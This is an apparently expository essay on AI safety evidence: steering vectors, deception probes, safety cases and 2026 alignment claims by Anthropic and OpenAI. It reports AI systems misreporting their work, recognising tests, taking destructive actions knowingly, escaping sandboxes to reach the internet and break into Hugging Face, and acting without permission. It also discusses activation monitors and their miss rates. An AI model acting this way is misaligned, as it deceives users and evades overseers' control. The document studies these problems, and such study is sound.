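Fixing the seed doesn't eliminate the differences between training runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order. Only the hardware, the software and tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic could vary. The correlation was 0.844, much closer to the correlation between models trained from different seeds than to the correlation between models that share a base. A developer who repeats a training recipe exactly should therefore still expect a model with somewhat different weaknesses.

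The overall failure rate behaved differently from the pattern of failures. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in the failure rate, though the uncertainty is wide (12 to 70 per cent). The base model accounted for about a third, and the last stage of training for the rest. Testing a single model can mislead even about the overall rate. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the full comparison 23 per cent of the time.

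The automated judge missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53 per cent, and a check against human labels lowered this to 28 per cent. The judge's errors don't seem to explain the main result, since human labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement between models with the same base. The largest models had only a billion parameters, so it is unknown whether bigger ones vary as much.

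Anyone repeating such comparisons should check that the models differ as described. Tang and colleagues found that some PolyPythias models published as having different initial weights had not been initialized with different seeds, so the team had to train replacements.

### From one model family to another

Models from different families may have hidden states of different lengths, so a researcher has to translate a direction from one model before using it in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared how well probes and steering vectors work after this translation in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and set their hypotheses and pass marks before running the experiments.

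They fitted linear maps between each pair of models on neutral text. Let M be the map that predicts model B's hidden state from model A's, and N the map in the other direction. A steering vector v is a displacement, so it becomes Mv in model B. A probe is a weighted sum w · h_A, and has to go the other way round. Since h_A ≈ Nh_B + b,

w · h_A ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant,

so the translated probe is Nᵀw. Mixing up the two rules would give the wrong vector.

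Sadeghi and Becker translated truthfulness and sentiment directions between models, covering all six ordered pairs, and compared each translated direction with the target model's own. Translated probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUC. Translated steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair.

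Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the rules Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, so the results are not a clear win for probes. They had defined 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak, and most of the steering results fell in between. AUC also overstates the probes' advantage because it is compressed near 1. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation between the classes instead, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of it and beat steering in nine cases. The maps fitted the test texts less well than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from poor translation. The study covered only three models, in overlapping pairs, so this is evidence of a tendency worth testing further and does not establish a general law.

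Part of the difficulty arises even within a single model, because the best probe is usually not the best steering vector. Suppose, for example, that the average hidden states of true and false statements differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The best probe almost ignores the first coordinate and has an AUC of 0.92, while a probe along the difference between the averages has an AUC of only 0.68. But if the model's answer depends equally on both coordinates, the difference between the averages is the better steering vector, because a push of the same length along the best probe's direction has only 73 per cent of the effect.

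In the real models, steering with the best truthfulness probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the mean difference, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. Good probe performance is therefore weak evidence that the same direction will change behaviour, even in the original model.

A researcher can also repeat the procedure that produced a vector instead of translating the vector. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues did this with three models in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026). They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and measured how often the written reasoning mentioned the cue. The steering vectors were meant to make the models mention it more often.

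Only the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably to steering. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, steering raised the share of replies that mentioned the professor from 62 to 89 per cent. Among replies that chose the suggested answer, the share that hid the cue fell from 31 to 5 per cent. The same procedure had almost no effect on Gemma-3 4B. Where steering worked, vectors made with one cue or dataset worked about as well on others. Across the four cues tested on one dataset, the accuracy of a probe for mentioning the cue didn't predict how well steering worked.

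In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction in each of six chat models by the same procedure. They then used steering vectors to push the models towards other traits, such as openness. In five models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in its effect on safety. In the sixth and smallest, Qwen 3B, it explained 2 per cent. Even among the other five, the same overlap had about five times as much effect in one model as in another, so an overlap that is safe in one model may be unsafe in another.

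The refusal direction can also be the wrong one to check. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed it from steering vectors that had weakened three models' safety. On average, this recovered less than half of the lost safety in each model. Removing a different direction, which they found by optimisation, recovered nearly all of the lost safety, or more than was lost.

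### Why a transferred reading is not a transferred guarantee

The AUC and the mean steering effect are averages, so they can hide individual failures. Suppose a probe scores each of 100 unsafe requests above all of 100 safe ones, but in the successor model one unsafe request scores below all the safe ones. The AUC falls from 1 to 0.99, about the largest loss Tsatsos found on XSTest, but any threshold low enough to catch that request would also flag every safe one.

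None of these studies bounds how much a probe's score can change on each request, which a guarantee would require. Even with such a bound, the developer would still need a reason to believe that a low score means safe behaviour in the new model. A low score is most likely to lose that meaning when a developer trains on the score itself, since using a measurement as a training target may change what it measures.

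## From an internal measurement to a claim about alignment

Suppose a developer had a probe for deception, a proof that its score stays below a threshold on every request in a large set, and a second proof that the bound still holds after fine-tuning. Users want to know whether the model deceives them, and to answer that, the developer also needs a definition of deception and a reason to think the score tracks it. A tighter proof would not reduce this specification gap, the mismatch between a formal statement and what people meant by it.

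### What "the model does not deceive its users" could mean formally

By one common definition, deceiving people means trying to make them believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Whether a model has deceived someone therefore depends on what it represents as true and what it is trying to do, as well as what it writes.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a coding agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running programs) to fix some software and run all 50 of its tests. A log records what the agent actually does.

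| What the agent does | What it reports | Deceptive? | Does the log contradict the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no tests | "All 50 tests passed" | yes | yes |
| Runs all 50 and misreads a failure as a pass | "All 50 tests passed" | no | yes |
| Skips ten tests that it expects to fail | "Every test I ran passed" | yes | no |

A bound on outputs might require that, for every task in a stated set, the probability that the report contradicts the log is at most 0.1 per cent. This is a good specification in that a program can check it without anyone having to interpret a hidden state. But it counts an honest mistake as a violation and does not count the misleading but true report in the last row. The developer could also require reports to list skipped tests, which would fix that case but not others like it. Most conversations also have no log. If a user asks whether an investment is safe,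 the scorer may not know the answer either, and a model has the most room to deceive on such questions.

A threshold on a probe's score could in principle separate the first two rows, since an agent's hidden states may differ between misreading a result and making one up. But what the probe detects depends on the examples used to fit it. If every deceptive example contained a false statement, the probe might give the last row a low score. If the examples came from models instructed to lie, the probe might have learned to detect the instruction.

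This problem is worse when deception is rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, miss five and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing which transcripts to review, but it doesn't justify claiming that the model never deceives anyone.

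A third candidate is a causal effect, such as a drop in the share of false reports from 20 to 2 per cent when a certain direction is removed. This shows that the direction contributes to false reports under the tested conditions, but not that it represents an intention to mislead. Removing it might just make the agent vaguer, much as steering towards refusal made models refuse harmless requests too. The remaining 2 per cent must also have another cause.

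An agent's aims are even harder to establish from internal measurements. An agent that reports honestly because it expects someone to read the log behaves the same on every logged task as one that would be honest anyway. They differ in what they would do if they believed nobody was checking. That is a counterfactual claim, the kind that Joshi and colleagues said needs the strongest evidence. Researchers can partly investigate it by suppressing the part of the hidden state that represents being tested and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, either the agent is honest without supervision or the suppression didn't work, and researchers need a separate experiment to tell which.

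### The argument for guarantees about the world

Some researchers think that safety claims about powerful systems should have mathematical guarantees despite these difficulties. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. For example, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also raise the problem that a deceptive system could recognise when it is being tested.

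Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the coding agent, the specification might limit the yearly probability of destroying data the user wanted to keep, and the world model would have to describe what each command does to the user's files. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

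Dalrymple and colleagues present interpretability as a way to strengthen tests. They suggest that researchers might divide a single network into parts, as engineers often do with a machine to calculate the chance that all its safeguards fail together. Such a calculation depends on the failures being independent, as does the Alignment Research Center's estimate for a catastrophe that needs three rare conditions.

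They acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. They list truthfulness among the properties one might want, and accept that nobody has an easy general way to formalise harm or causing it. They suggest, among other things, using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. This should help if the specifications have different faults, but not if none of them covers true but misleading statements.

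The best-known objections to formal verification concern the world model. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology are nowhere near having complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they were, a prover would need accurate data on starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them. Hatfield-Dodds is blunter in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that some proposals need advances in biology comparable to a thousand years of progress. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but thinks it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

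Supporters have replied that formal methods stayed rare because proofs took so much work, and that AI systems are getting much better at writing them. They also expect future attackers, human or artificial, to be strong enough to make ordinary engineering inadequate. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about effort, but they don't do much about the missing rules, because an easier proof still needs a correct description of the world to start from. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using cautious assumptions in the world model where knowledge is incomplete, but a system that has to treat nearly every action as possibly harmful can't do much.

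For deception, I think the objection has even more force than it has in biology.

Proving that a reply leaves nobody with a false belief would require the world model to predict what people conclude from what they read.

The approach looks most promising where the specification refers only to software. For example, "No program in this sandbox can open an outside connection" can be specified without a theory of honesty. Even then, the world model can leave something out. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A proof based on a world model that omitted that service would have remained valid even though the model reached the internet.

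### How much interpretability can contribute to assurance

Developers who can't prove that a model is safe can still make a safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts fine-tuning as development. A successor model would therefore need its own safety case. Because a safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, a probe or a circuit can contribute to it without being conclusive on its own.

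People disagree about how far to rely on such evidence. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) would rely on it heavily, with certification bodies running standardised interventions on each version of a model to confirm that its safety-relevant circuits still behave the same way, and insurers using circuits to assess risk. This is a position paper from a company's research lab, and nobody has built the system it describes. It also acknowledges that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and warns of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that do not hold up under scrutiny. The proposed test could also fail a good model. In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues followed, individual attention heads stopped doing a job and others took over, with no loss of ability.

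Neel Nanda, who then led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took nearly the opposite view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to give highly reliable assurance about very capable systems. Interpretability tools leave errors that researchers can't fully measure, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because it may fail in different cases from the other layers.

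His team developed this into a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and turned to specific safety problems, measuring progress on tasks where researchers can check the result. One example it wanted to follow was an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test, and misbehaviour rose somewhat. The experiment didn't require a full account of the network, and it gave information about how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test, which an ordinary test can't provide.

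Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that understanding a mechanism matters most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as honesty and scheming would. The Alignment Research Center's revised plan similarly needs complete explanations, because a partial one might omit the scheming.

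Both sides have a point, and they are partly discussing different claims. Partial tools can reveal a problem, but to claim that there is none, a developer needs to know that the search left nothing out. The centre couldn't establish that even for a network with 432 parameters. For models in use today, then, only the pragmatic programme can supply evidence, and that evidence won't support a claim that nothing is wrong.

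### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each major model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

This is the distinction between the first two rows of the coding agent table. A log can show that an agent deleted the wrong files, but researchers have to examine the agent's internals to learn whether the agent represented the deletion as forbidden. The finding therefore helps developers work out what to fix. It doesn't put an upper limit on how often such actions occur, and it depends on the researchers having interpreted the internal features correctly.

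The alignment claims for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, rest heavily on behavioural tests. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and it says the testing still has limits. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to a company-wide Risk Report from August for the reasoning.

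A model can score well on an alignment audit and still do poorly on a narrower property. In tests of agents without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so the two results may have a common cause. The model would rank very differently if alignment were defined as refusing harmful requests than if it were judged by the audit.

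Outside testing doesn't provide the missing evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days (METR, 2026). It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and stated that it did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

The tests also may not measure what their names suggest. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* examines an earlier model's card and raises three concerns. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning that it doesn't write down. The card may underestimate how often the model recognises a test. And the AI graders came largely from the model's own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, which is the independence problem again. The critique calls the card thorough and honest about its limits, and concludes only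 that some of its verdicts are too confident.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument as numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that is present across contexts and unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four further claims support it with weaker wording, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weaker premises can support a stronger conclusion if they could be wrong for different reasons. If a model could mislead Anthropic about several of the premises at once, for instance by recognising tests, the conclusion should be weaker.

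Anthropic is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, claiming that the expected harm is low but leaving open whether such misalignment exists. It also lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### What OpenAI claims

OpenAI's most concrete use of internal measurements is in monitoring. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers now inspect a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models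 it monitors.

Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitor, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The September model that escaped through the DNS service triggered an alert within 15 minutes. The replay is encouraging, but it was an easier test than a live incident because OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident when it built the monitor, so the September alert is better evidence. Neither result shows how many incidents the monitor misses.

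The order of the layers matters because if later reviewers see only what the activation classifiers flag, they can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the classifiers missed. If each of two stages catches 95 per cent of the real problems that reach it, together they catch about 90 per cent. A sandbox, by contrast, can still stop an action that no monitor noticed.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise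 tests, and block training if the rate passes a set threshold. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked good, the model might learn to hide its plans, and the reasoning would no longer be useful as evidence, a risk that also applies to training on probe scores.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list that would be far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at a forbidden action as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model strategically gave up. Under that definition, identifying an incident would depend more on what the model was trying to do, which is harder to establish from a log.

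By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI nevertheless says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing, with no live internet access for frontier training. This is a sensible response to the specification gap, since "can't reach the internet" is much easier to define and test than "wouldn't misuse the internet". Sandboxing works less well after release, when people want the model to have access to things.

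### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, because it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had or hadn't taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

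Both reasons concern behaviour, and the comparison was with the previous model. Jain's description of the deception also matches the easiest part of the coding example to specify, where a record of the model's actions can contradict its report. OpenAI didn't need a theory of the model's aims to decide that such reports were unacceptable. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

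Behavioural tests work well here because a clear rise in false reports justifies holding a model back, whatever the mechanism. Good results are weaker grounds for releasing one, as OpenAI had found two months earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that showed unwanted behaviour the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen and restored limited access under monitoring. It writes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

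OpenAI hopes to use the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning. That makes sense if the deception came from the later training, but there is reason to check. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a base had almost the same pattern of weaknesses to jailbreaks, even after separate safety training. Nobody has shown whether deception also carries over from a shared base. Comparing the internals of the base model and the failed version might help locate the cause, but the next version will still need the tests.

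### What the next training run can reuse

A developer preparing a safety case for a new model can reuse most of the methods for checking from an earlier model's safety case, but most of the earlier results won't apply to the new model.

| Part of the case | Use for the next model |
|---|---|
| Definition of the property and scoring rule | Keep unchanged, so that results are comparable |
| Behavioural test suite | Reuse, add cases from recent failures, and run it again |
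| Method for finding a probe or direction | Reuse, then refit or recalibrate on the new model |
| Proof that a verifier is sound | Reuse for the same architecture, and rerun the verifier |
| Evidence that a sandbox holds | Reuse if the software is unchanged, but attack it again with the stronger model |
| Failure rates, thresholds and safety margins | Measure again |

Results from earlier models can support part of the case for a new one. Of the four claims that support Anthropic's conclusion about pervasive misalignment, one rests on experience with prior models and another on experience with adversarially designed training processes. Both can count towards the case for a new model if its training is similar. The third concerns the training processes of the models in the report, so a new training process requires a new argument. The fourth rests on an alignment assessment, which someone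 has to repeat for the new model. Anthropic also warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken the first two claims.

An argument that relies on an earlier model's risk rating has to change when that rating does, even if the newer model's weights have not changed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low", and Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

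Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This matters because, as work on subliminal learning shows, a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that look clean. If a teacher turns out to have been deceptive, the safety cases of its students need new evidence too.

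Developers also need a rule for when a new case is due. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The leaders would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but its values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. It also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more capable, and harder to monitor, without reaching the limit that would require a new case.
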